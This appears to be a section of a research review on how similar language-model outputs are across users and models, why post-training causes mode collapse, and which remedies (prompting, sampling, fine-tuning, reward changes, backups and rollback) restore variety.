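An audit result describes a particular model, with particular instructions, used on a particular group of people. Suppose an auditor examines a CV-ranking tool in January. In March the vendor replaces the underlying model, in May the employer adds a description of its culture to the system prompt, and in June it starts using the tool for warehouse jobs as well as office jobs. By then the January result is weak evidence about the tool in use, but the audit remains valid under New York City's Local Law 144 until the following January unless the changes amount to a new tool. The city's rules don't specify when they do.

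Each of these changes can alter the results. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring test, adding a real company's details to the prompt widened the racial gaps. A new cut-off score can shift the impact ratio even if the model and prompt stay the same, and so can a new use, because it brings different applicants.

Readers can rarely check for such changes from the published summaries. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use in 86% of the audits, although the law requires it, and without version numbers they often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between 2023 and 2024. Some employers and auditors had erased the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that laws require a version number for each tool and a permanent public archive. For a tool built on a language model, the record would also need to include the system prompt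 and the cut-off score, and the employer would have to repeat the audit when either changed.

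## How similar are AI outputs across users and models?

Audits such as New York's compare how one tool treats different groups of people. To measure homogenization, researchers compare outputs with each other, and the result depends on whose outputs they compare. One claim is that a single model repeats itself when many people make the same request. Another is that different models give similar answers, so switching assistants adds little variety. A third is that people who use AI produce work that is more alike than it would otherwise be. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a model might offer everyone the same ten story ideas, and writers might still turn them into very different stories.

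The evidence is strong for the first claim and fairly good for the second. Experiments support the third, but data from real websites so far do not.

### Measuring variety

Most studies compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

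Here a · b is the result of multiplying the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adding the products, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the embeddings when treated as arrows. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and a score near 0 usually means the texts are unrelated. For a pool of responses, researchers average the score over every pair, so fifty responses require 1,225 comparisons.

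Average similarity can hide whether a set of answers contains more than one idea. Suppose nine of ten answers are nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.95 to one another, and the tenth has a different idea and a similarity of 0.70 to the rest. The average across all pairs is 0.90. Ten loose paraphrases of a single idea, each with a similarity of 0.90 to the others, have the same average.

The effective number of ideas distinguishes these pools. Researchers sort the answers by idea, work out each idea's share *p*, and take the exponential of the entropy:

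effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Three equally common ideas give an effective number of 3. Shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give an entropy of 0.64 and an effective number of about 1.9, so the pool is about as varied as one with two equally common ideas. The ten paraphrases above score 1, and the pool with one odd answer scores about 1.4. This measure needs no embeddings, but someone has to decide whether "time is a river" and "time is a stream" are the same idea.

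Cosine similarity can also depend on how long the texts are. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With embeddings from DeBERTa, a model not trained to compare sentences, average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. With one model trained for that purpose, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612, and with another it hardly changed. A score of 0.8 also has no fixed meaning across models, because two random comments averaged 0.92 with DeBERTa and 0.11 with the most stable of the three models.

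### The "Artificial Hivemind"

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for the first two claims. The researchers collected 26,070 real requests to GPT-4 that had many acceptable answers, such as writing a motto or a product description. They then sent 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and sampled 50 responses per request from each model. The paper reports detailed results for 25 of the models.

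The models repeated themselves heavily. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity among the 50 responses was above 0.8. Min-p, a sampling method intended to increase variety, reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from unrelated companies, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, though this is less surprising because both come from Alibaba.

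In the paper's most quoted example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and plotted 1,250 responses in two dimensions. The responses formed two clusters, a larger one of metaphors likening time to a river and a smaller one likening it to a weaver.

### One river and a long tail

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this account in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They asked 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, collecting 50 responses per model and topic, or 9,000 in total. A two-dimensional plot captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the responses' embeddings, so it could make the responses look simpler than they were. Clustering methods applied to the full embeddings found more than two clusters for every topic.

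They also had a language model label what each of the 750 time metaphors compared time to, without using embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. The weaver appeared in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor (18.4%) or a pickpocket (16.4%), and many other comparisons were rarer still. In responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of their own models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

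The many rare metaphors make the responses look more varied than they were. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 when all were counted, but 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in the 132 responses that listed metaphors instead of choosing one. Among the 617 responses that settled on a single metaphor, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number was 1.9. There was one dominant idea, not two as originally described, but the worry largely remains because someone who asks one of these models for a metaphor about time will probably get a river.

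Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so it exaggerates how repetitive the models are in general.

### Why a similarity of 0.8 is a low bar

The more serious criticism is that Jiang and colleagues gave only one baseline, the similarity between responses to different requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. For example, comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief express different ideas, but both metaphors are short English sentences about time, and their embeddings reflect those shared features too.

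Schaeffer and colleagues measured the similarity between responses that answered the same request with different ideas. They identified different ideas either by clustering the embeddings, for 50 requests, or by having a language model read the responses, for 15 requests. With clustering, the median similarity was 0.72, and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. With the language model, the median was 0.70, and 20% scored above 0.8. A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two responses share an idea.

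An effect remains after this correction. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, which is 1.9 times the rate for different-idea pairs under the first method and 3.1 times the rate under the second. The comparison is rough because each pair in the original study came from a single model, while the different-idea pairs came from a pool of 43 models. Schaeffer and colleagues also found an average within-model similarity of 0.805 across their 15 more recent models, so the repetition had not disappeared.

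Another of the original measurements is hard to interpret without a baseline. When Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar responses to a request, those responses came from about eight of the 25 models on average. All 50 would come from one model if every model wrote in its own way, and about 22 models would be represented if they were interchangeable. Eight lies between the two, but nobody has worked out what the figure would be for 25 independent writers.

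Neither study measured how much people's answers to the same requests would vary. This matters because people have long compared time to a river, a habit Schaeffer and colleagues trace back to Heraclitus. The models are reproducing human writing faithfully if 85% of people would also choose a river, but narrowing it if only 20% would. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small crowdsourced pilot to find out, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected AI had written most of them.

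Jiang and colleagues have apparently not published a separate reply, but the current version of their paper is more cautious than the one their critics quote. It describes "two visually prominent regions" in the plot and says that the similarity of random pairs is "not a matched baseline". The critics' other main point, that rewording a request can increase variety, concerns remedies more than the size of the problem.

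### Models compared with people

A later study, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026), includes a human baseline, though for different requests. It uses 390 requests in 13 languages from a dataset in which volunteers had written answers, usually about three per request. It samples 50 responses to each request from 23 open models.

All three studies used the same OpenAI embedding model, so their figures are on the same scale:

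| Pair of answers | Similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different people | 0.66 (average) | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, models expressing different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different models | 0.75 (average) | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, different models | 0.71 to 0.82 (averages for pairs of models) | Jiang and colleagues |
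| Same request, same model | 0.86 (average) | Davey and colleagues |

Because the requests differ between studies, the safest comparisons are among the three figures from Davey and colleagues, which support both sides of the dispute. Most of the similarity between different models also appears between people, as the critics suspected. But answers from different models were still more similar than people's answers by 0.09, and answers from a single model were more similar than people's by 0.20. By this measure, switching models restores about half of the lost variety.

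The 0.20 difference is the better established of the two. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', which could have made them look more alike. But when Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and used another embedding model, the gap within models barely changed, from 0.143 to 0.134. It also appeared in a measure that only counts shared sequences of letters. They did not repeat either check for the gap between different models. The first comparison is also slightly unfair because it compares 50 answers from one model with single answers from several people, since one person can't give 50 fresh answers to the same question.

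Diversity scores can mislead. Some of the smallest models appeared unusually varied in Japanese and Basque, but when the researchers read the output, they found it incoherent.

### One-word answers from 105 models

One-word answers avoid most of these measurement problems, because two answers either match or don't. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent each model 96 requests, such as "Name a tree," eight times each. The first editions covered 44 models, and the October 2026 edition covers 105, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1.

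In Parikh's test of one-word answers across 96 categories, "oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. One answer took at least 80% of the total in 28 of the categories. When the request was for any English word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The one-word limit did not cause this repetition, since "oak" still came first in 95% of the answers when Parikh removed the limit.

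When models don't give the most common answer, they tend to give the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiments they named other than ketchup were mustard. Asking a second or third assistant for something different may therefore produce only the second most common answer.

People's answers vary much more than the models' do. In 20 categories, Parikh compared the models with published data on the first examples American students thought of around 2004. On average, the most common answer in a category accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. For trees, only 31% of the students named an oak first. In the 14 categories with full data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models, counting one vote per model, and 8.9 for people.

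The comparison isn't a matched experiment, because the students listed as many examples as they could and Parikh used the first, whereas the models gave one answer to one request. It also doesn't cover style or longer creative work. But the difference is large and in the same direction as the results from embeddings.

Some models were more conventional than others. Parikh scored each by how surprising its answers were, in bits, given the other models' answers. Each additional bit means the answers were half as likely. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional at 1.00, and Microsoft's small Phi-4 was the least at 5.30. Several of the unconventional models moved much closer to the rest when set to always give their most likely answer, so some of their originality came from randomness.

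### Are newer models more alike?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, using the 100 requests from the Hivemind study and a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a shoe. The study divided the releases into nine successive periods and measured the distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between models from different companies within each period. A lower distance means more similar answers.

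The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the creativity test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the real requests. Patel and colleagues randomly selected a model to represent each company 1,000 times, and the distance fell every time.

Even with those selections, length could still affect the results, and Liu and Shu list this study among those with that weakness. Patel and colleagues turned each model's whole list of uses into one embedding, so if newer models write longer lists, the lists could look more alike even if the ideas in them are as varied as before.

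The one-word census doesn't have this problem, and its trend is less clear. Newer releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen gave more conventional answers than older ones, but several of the latest Claude models gave less conventional answers. Once Parikh separated small models from flagships, the overall trend was no longer distinguishable from chance. Models may well be converging on some creative tasks, but it is too early to call this a general rule.

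### What happens to people's work

The first evidence that AI makes people's own work more alike came from experiments. In the best known, a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, some writers received story ideas from a language model and others worked alone. Evaluators rated the assisted stories as more creative and better written, but the stories were also more similar to one another. Another 2024 experiment, by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, found that ideas people developed with ChatGPT were also more alike. Each user nevertheless felt more productive, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human-computer interaction conference. Padmakumar and He reported less variety in essays written with a model's help.

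Given these results, a writer has good reason to accept an idea that improves their own story, even if it makes the stories as a whole less varied.

Liu and Shu checked whether the story result depended on the choice of embedding. Doshi and Hauser had estimated the effect of receiving one AI idea at 0.56 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the typical assisted story would score higher than about 71% of the unassisted ones. With three other embedding models, the effect was between 0.29 and 0.50. The assisted stories were also 10% to 17% longer, and adjusting for length in one of the models reduced the effect to 0.21, which is only borderline significant (p = 0.06). The result holds up, but the effect may be smaller than first reported.

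A common adjustment to text embeddings reversed the finding that AI-assisted stories were more alike than unassisted ones. Researchers sometimes subtract the average embedding from every text, to remove what all the texts share, and then rescale the results to equal length. The assisted stories were closer to the average, so the subtraction left only small, mostly random differences, which the rescaling magnified. This made the assisted stories look more varied than the unassisted ones. Measuring each story's distance from the centre of its own group, without rescaling, again showed that the assisted stories were more alike.

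In field data, one reported case of homogenization turned out to mostly reflect comment length. Liu reported that comments by conservatives on a Reddit forum became more alike after ChatGPT's release, while those by liberals on a similar forum changed much less. To test this, Liu and Shu later replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any group and any month. This erased everything except length, but it reproduced 81% of the reported difference between the groups. Conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until 2022 and then stopped, and this change affected the similarity measure. When Liu and Shu properly controlled for length, the difference was no longer significant.

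They found the same error when analyzing 575,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. On two technical sites, similarity appeared to jump by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release. But answers had also become longer, and a replacement that kept only length produced an even larger jump. After correcting for length, they found no increase in uniformity on the technical sites with any of the three embedding models.

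The field data don't refute the experiments. In the story experiment, everyone had a similar task and the assisted writers used the same model. On a forum, people write about many subjects and nobody knows which of them used AI, so a real effect among a minority of users could easily disappear in the average. Writing can also become more similar in style without becoming more similar in content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* cites Sourati and colleagues, who analyzed 880,000 texts and found that language models preserved the core content but made the writing more uniform and less complex.

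*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most of this research concerns people who remain in charge and receive suggestions from AI. The results of that research may not apply when AI writes nearly everything and a person only edits or approves it.

### Whose culture and language?

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a survey of research on output variety, reports that models' default moral and cultural values tend to match those of the United States and of English-speaking Protestant countries. Models also answer questions about Western countries better than questions about others, and their answers to the same question can change with the language it is asked in. The survey does not quantify this Western lean.

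The one-word census compared models' answers with those of American students on everyday examples, not values. In the 14 categories with full data, 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one student had also given, but the models' favourite matched the students' in only five. The clearest difference was in naming a country. The United States was the first answer of 66% of the students but came up only twice in 820 answers from the models, which more often named Japan, France or Canada. At least when the question is in English, the models' answers fall within the range that Americans give, but the most common answers often differ.

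In all 13 languages for which Davey and colleagues provide figures, one model's answers were more alike than different people's, by between 0.076 in Basque and 0.270 in Russian. Answers from different models were also more alike than different people's in every language except Basque. These comparisons are within each language, so they can't show whether a model's Japanese answers resemble its English ones. Ten of the 13 languages are European, and none is from South Asia.

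The gap was larger when a model was better at translating into the language. Basque had the smallest gap and was among the three languages the models handled worst. This is a correlation, so a model's fluency may not be what reduces variety. If the pattern holds, though, speakers of less-resourced languages can expect better but more repetitive answers as models improve.

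## Why do outputs converge, and what makes them more varied?

Different models give similar answers partly because they learn from much the same text. Post-training then makes each model concentrate on a few likely answers when many would be acceptable, a problem researchers call mode collapse. Remedies change the request, the way the model picks its words, or the training.

### Shared training data

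Developers train base models on overlapping collections of web pages, books and code, so the models can independently come to give the same answers the highest probability. Parikh compared one-word answers from 105 models and also tested several open base models before any post-training. For each of 96 categories, the test calculated which of about six of the most popular answers was most probable under each base model. The most popular answer overall ranked first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

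Word frequency doesn't explain which answers models favour. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot", but only four of 828 answers named it as a vegetable, while 92% named the carrot. If models chose words in proportion to their frequency, the favourite would make up 12% of answers on average, instead of 63%. Models may favour the carrot because texts often present it as a typical vegetable, but Parikh didn't test that.

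### Where the variety disappears

A base model can name "oak" most often and still name other trees fairly often. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much of this variety each training stage removed from Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published versions from every stage. They collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 sets of tasks and defined variety as one minus the average similarity of the answers' embeddings.

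The Think version of Olmo 3 reasons before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. RL-Zero is a group of experimental versions made by applying reward training directly to the base model. The middle columns show the change in variety as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Reward training | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
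| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Training on example answers reduced variety the most. Two AI models wrote all of Think's examples, and Karouzos and colleagues link its steep loss of variety to that narrow source. Instruct's examples came from more models, but its training started from the fine-tuned Think model, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of using more sources. Both versions also ended with little more than a third of the base model's variety. Using more sources may have changed when the loss happened without reducing the total.

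Parikh found the same pattern in a larger model, OLMo 3.1 32B. The share of its answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% in the base version to 54% after training on examples, and then only to 57% with further training. Part of the first increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all. The base model already ranked the most common answer first in 68% of categories, and that figure didn't change. In this model, the preference mostly existed before fine-tuning, which made the model give the preferred answer much more often.

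Fine-tuning can also make a model favour one word. When asked for any word, the OLMo base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but the fine-tuned version produced it 14% of the time. One possible source is a set of training examples featuring a made-up random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word.

### What reward training does to probabilities

Reward training raises the average score of a model's answers, usually with a penalty for moving away from a reference model (often the model as it was before this stage). For each prompt, it then maximises

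average reward − β × average of ln(p ÷ q)

Here *p* is an answer's probability under the new model, *q* is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Both averages are over the new model's answers. The average of ln(p ÷ q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise.

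To find the best possible model, give each answer a target probability

t = q × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the targets add up to 1. Rearranging gives reward = β ln(t ÷ q) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the first formula cancels *q* and leaves

β ln Z − β × average of ln(p ÷ t)

The first term is fixed, and the average in the second is another KL divergence, so the total is highest when *p* equals *t*. The best model therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward ÷ β).

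Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards differ by 0.2, and β is 0.1. The higher-reward answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so their probabilities are 88% and 12%. If β is 0.01, the ratio is e²⁰, or about 485 million to one.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the formula produces collapse by design. The mathematics is the same, but a probability above zero can be too small to matter in practice, since an answer that appears once in 485 million attempts is no use to someone who wants a second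 idea. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to collapse to the average reward itself, and treats the penalty only as a counterweight.

If two answers earn equal rewards, the formula preserves their original ratio. A good answer with a probability of 5% stays far behind an equally good one at 95%, however weak the penalty is. Reward training of this kind therefore can't be expected to restore variety that an earlier stage removed. (Olmo 3's reward training had no such penalty, so the formula doesn't describe it.)

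Mode collapse can also hurt performance on problems with a definite answer. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that reward training often makes a model more likely to succeed on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. A model that always tries the same method gains little from trying again.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Human raters may push models towards typical answers by giving slightly higher marks to text that sounds familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers, by comparing 6,874 pairs of answers with the same mark for correctness. Raters tended to give the higher mark for helpfulness to the answer to which a base model gave a higher probability. Familiarity may not be the only reason, since clear writing is also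 easier to predict and the pairs were matched only on correctness.

To see what such a bias would do, let the reward be an answer's true quality plus α × ln(q), where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best model gives each answer a weight of

q^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

With α at 0.2 and β at 0.1, the exponent on *q* is 3. If two equally good answers have reference probabilities of 60% and 40%, their cubes are 0.216 and 0.064. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give the more typical answer a probability of about 77% after training and the other about 23%.

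Raters' bias is unlikely to be the main cause in every model, because much of the variety can be lost before preference training begins. In Zhang and colleagues' test of Tülu 3 70B, another open model, the variety score for poems fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after training on examples, and then to 10.8% after preference training.

### Training on AI-generated text

Mode collapse differs from model collapse, which can follow when models train repeatedly on other models' output. A model with mode collapse can usually still give rarer answers but seldom does, whereas in model collapse, rare cases disappear from the training data itself. Suppose 1% of a model's texts mention an unusual custom, and the next model learns from 100 of those texts. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions the custom (0.99^100). If none does, later models can't learn about it unless someone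 adds other data.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites two 2024 papers showing that repeated training on model output removes rare cases. But as Parikh notes, that research simulated the process. Developers can avoid the worst case by keeping their older human text and adding new text.

Evidence from released models suggests that models do lose variety in training but can regain some of it. Olmo 3's Instruct version regained a median of 40% of the variety lost in the first stage of Think's training, even though its new examples also came from AI models. DeepSeek's v3-0324 chat model, which learned from the output of a related reasoning model, gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories. A later model from the same base, v3.2, did so in only seven categories. Runaway collapse therefore looks avoidable,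 though these cases cover only one or two rounds of training.

AI-written training data that is too uniform is a more immediate risk. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 maths questions each and trained smaller models on those questions. Questions from ordinary prompts lowered the smaller models' average accuracy on maths tests from 32.8% to 30.6%. Questions from prompts designed to increase variety raised it to between 36.1% and 37.5%.

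### Temperature, cutoffs and reasoning

The oldest way to make outputs more varied is to raise the temperature. A temperature of T raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. Suppose a model asked for a tree gives "oak" a probability of 90%, ten other trees 9% between them, and 10,000 unsuitable words the remaining 1%. At a temperature of 1.5, "oak" falls to about 39% and the other trees double to about 18%, but the unsuitable words rise to about 42%.

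Cutoff rules are meant to remove nonsense. Top-k keeps only the *k* most likely words, top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, and min-p drops words that are much less likely than the most likely word. These rules work well only if suitable words rank above unsuitable ones, but in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the two mixed together in the rankings of the 14 models they studied. The loss of suitable words also builds up over a text. If a rule keeps 80% of the good continuations at each of ten choices, only about 11% of the good texts remain possible.

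Banayeeanzade and colleagues tuned each sampling rule to give the most variety while keeping at least 80% of the output valid. Variety was 0.25 with no cutoff or with top-p, 0.29 with min-p and 0.33 with top-k. It rose to 0.40 when only the first two steps were restricted to tokens already judged suitable, so the models had good alternatives that the standard rules missed. These differences are all small compared with the variation between tests.

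In the Hivemind study, Jiang and colleagues found a similarly weak result for min-p and concluded that the solution had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p was a poor choice of test, because a reanalysis of the human evaluations run by min-p's developers found no gain in variety or quality.

Many services don't let customers control the temperature. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which should remove nearly all randomness, answers from 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before. Those models included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. Requests for a higher temperature may have just as little effect.

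Turning off a model's reasoning may make its outputs slightly more varied. Of 25 models that allow this, 22 gave less conventional answers with reasoning off than with their usual reasoning settings. But Karouzos and colleagues found that suppressing Think's reasoning restored almost no variety and cut accuracy on maths and programming by 18 to 32%. They conclude that changes made after training can't solve the problem alone, which is a broad conclusion given that they tested only one such change.

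### Asking for several answers with probabilities

To make outputs more varied, Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks for several responses, usually five, with a probability for each. The prompt can also ask for unlikely responses only, such as those with a probability below 10%. They reason that the most typical reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, while the most typical reply to a request for five jokes is a list of different ones.

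In creative writing, verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as an ordinary prompt. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), human raters scored pairs of poems 1.90 with an ordinary prompt, 2.07 when the model listed several poems, and 2.39 with verbalized sampling. For jokes, the scores were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so nearly all the benefit came from asking for a list.

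*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also questions whether the probabilities matter. When GPT-4o produced up to 100 answers to simple questions, a plain request for a list reached 92.8% coverage, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized sampling prompt. A similar system prompt without probabilities reached 76.3%, so the rest of the prompt evidently mattered more than the probabilities.

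The effect on quality is also disputed. Zhang and colleagues describe the quality of poems as comparable but acknowledge that both plain lists and the standard version of their method lower it somewhat, especially in smaller models. An AI judge scored quality, and human raters judged only variety. In a separate test, *Creative Priming* (2026) found that verbalized sampling lowered the judge's score from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. Its own method, which has another model write a creative cue for each request, produced less variety but scored higher than ordinary prompting on all four models tested.

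*Gacha Decoding* (2026) reports that stories shrank to single sentences unless the prompt also specified a length. The model also has to write five answers when one might be enough, and someone has to choose among them.

### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested simpler changes to the prompt in their study of metaphors. They asked for a "creative" metaphor, for one without clichés, or for one from an unexpected domain. In other versions, they told the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to predict what most models would say and then do something else.

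All five made the embeddings more varied. With the poet instruction, which had the largest effect, the effective number of directions in which the pooled responses differed rose from 44 to 120. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea accounted for about 35% of the classifiable responses, down from 48%.

It is less clear that the responses contained more ideas. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the share of responses with no classifiable idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of those responses may be highly original and others vague, but Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality, so their test can't distinguish them.

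Asking for originality can also make models converge on new common answers. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", they named 12 different fruits, compared with four for "a fruit", but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

### Training for variety

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. They measured the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, then divided the model's figure by the figure for people. For example, if people's answers split 50%, 30% and 20% among three options, two answers match 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). If a model's answers split 80%, 15% and 5%, two match 66.5% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.75.

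Three of the four models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 training examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. The fourth model started close to it, but its ratio on one survey rose to 2.2 early in training. Survey questions have fixed options and plenty of human answers to learn from, so these results are encouraging evidence for simulating surveys but weaker evidence for writing stories.

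The choice of examples also affects how varied stories are. *PRISM* (2026) fine-tunes models on deliberately varied texts and adds random noise. Replacing the selected texts with randomly sampled ones reduced variety by 3.6 to 4.6 points, even with the noise kept.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead. Their method raises the reward of good but unlikely answers until they are as probable as a good answer that the reference model already favours. If two answers have equal rewards and the reference model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, then with a β of 0.1, adding about 0.04 (0.1 × ln 1.5) to the less likely answer's reward makes them equally probable. The researchers report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. The method depends on reliably recognising good answers, which is harder for poems than for maths.

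Another option is to put some of the base model's layers back into the finished assistant. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that this increased variety on open-ended questions while keeping nearly all answers correct, and that it also worked when combined with verbalized sampling.

### When more variety is a fault

Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together needs the same correct answer every time. Someone else may need both consistency and variety in a single reply. Dhingra gives the example of a person with severe chronic pain, who needs consistent facts and safe doses but a wide range of possible treatments.

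Some of the variety that post-training removes consists of mistakes. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers only. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss of variety remained, so nearly all of it came from eliminating errors. On maths problems 57% to 64% remained, and on a test of following precise instructions 83% did. RL-Zero's variety came with much lower accuracy, as those models solved only 50% to 61% of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think.

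In creative writing, the trade-off between quality and variety depends on who is reading. An AI judge preferred the finished Olmo 3 models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. This helps someone who wants one good story, but may not help a teacher who gives a whole class the same assignment.

Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, taking the majority answer from 16 attempts made every Olmo 3 version less accurate, because the models kept repeating the same misconception.

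More variation is not always better. Think's stories used much more varied wording than the base model's, but their meanings were more alike, so a user who asks for another version may get the same plot in different words. In a hiring tool, random variation would be unfair, because two identical applications could get different scores. Models can also vary too much. In Skobelev and colleagues' study, two of the four models wrote programs that differed from one another more than people's did, and fine-tuning on human programs brought their variation closer to the human level.

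### Who can apply these remedies

Anyone can ask for several answers or reword a request to get more varied outputs. A business that builds on another company's model can put such instructions in its system prompt and, if the service allows it, adjust the temperature. Fine-tuning requires the model's weights or a service that offers fine-tuning, and restoring layers requires the weights of both the assistant and its base model. Changing the rewards is mainly an option for whoever does the post-training.

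Schaeffer and colleagues point out that developers could rewrite users' prompts automatically, so users wouldn't need to know these techniques. It isn't clear whether any major developer does this to increase variety. In October 2026, Parikh still described post-training that protects variety as something that might reach products, and suggested that developers don't track this kind of sameness before release. Several recent Claude models gave less conventional answers than their predecessors, but the cause is unknown.

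Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to train on the output of several teacher models with different training, rather than only one or two. At least one current training recipe, Beam's, risks making outputs less varied because it used only two teachers, both from the same base model.

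## Do backups and multiple models protect against shared failures?

Redundancy can mean keeping a copy of a system or an alternative to it. A hospital that runs the same AI assistant on two servers can keep using it if one server fails, but both copies will give the same wrong answer about a patient. To catch that error, the hospital needs a model or a person that makes different mistakes.

### Backups, fallbacks and rollback

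In its April 2024 draft, NIST recommended policies on "GAI data redundancy, including model weights and other system artifacts" (GAI is generative AI). It labelled this action "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" without explaining why. Most of the draft's related actions survive in NIST's final profile of July 2024:

| Draft action | Final profile |
|---|---|
| Have policies on redundant copies of data, weights and other artifacts | Kept word for word, now labelled "Harmful Bias and Homogenization" |
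| Look for over-reliance on outside suppliers and identify fallbacks | Kept, but mentions only over-reliance on outside data |
| Test fallback technologies, which may include manual processing | Kept |
| Plan alternatives for downstream users in case the system goes down | No separate action, but a broader one on deactivation mentions alternative processes |
| Use version control for models and datasets, to allow rollback | Dropped, though another action mentions version control for tracking changes |

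Rollback is the main way a backup helps against these harms, so dropping it is odd. A developer can return to the version it used before a harmful update, as xAI did after Grok's antisemitic posts. Part of Grok's instructions triggered those posts, so a useful backup includes the system prompt, filter settings and score thresholds as well as the weights.

A company that rents a closed model can save its own prompts and settings but not the model's weights, so it can return to an earlier version only if the vendor still offers it. NIST advises customers to check their contracts for terms that allow arbitrary termination.

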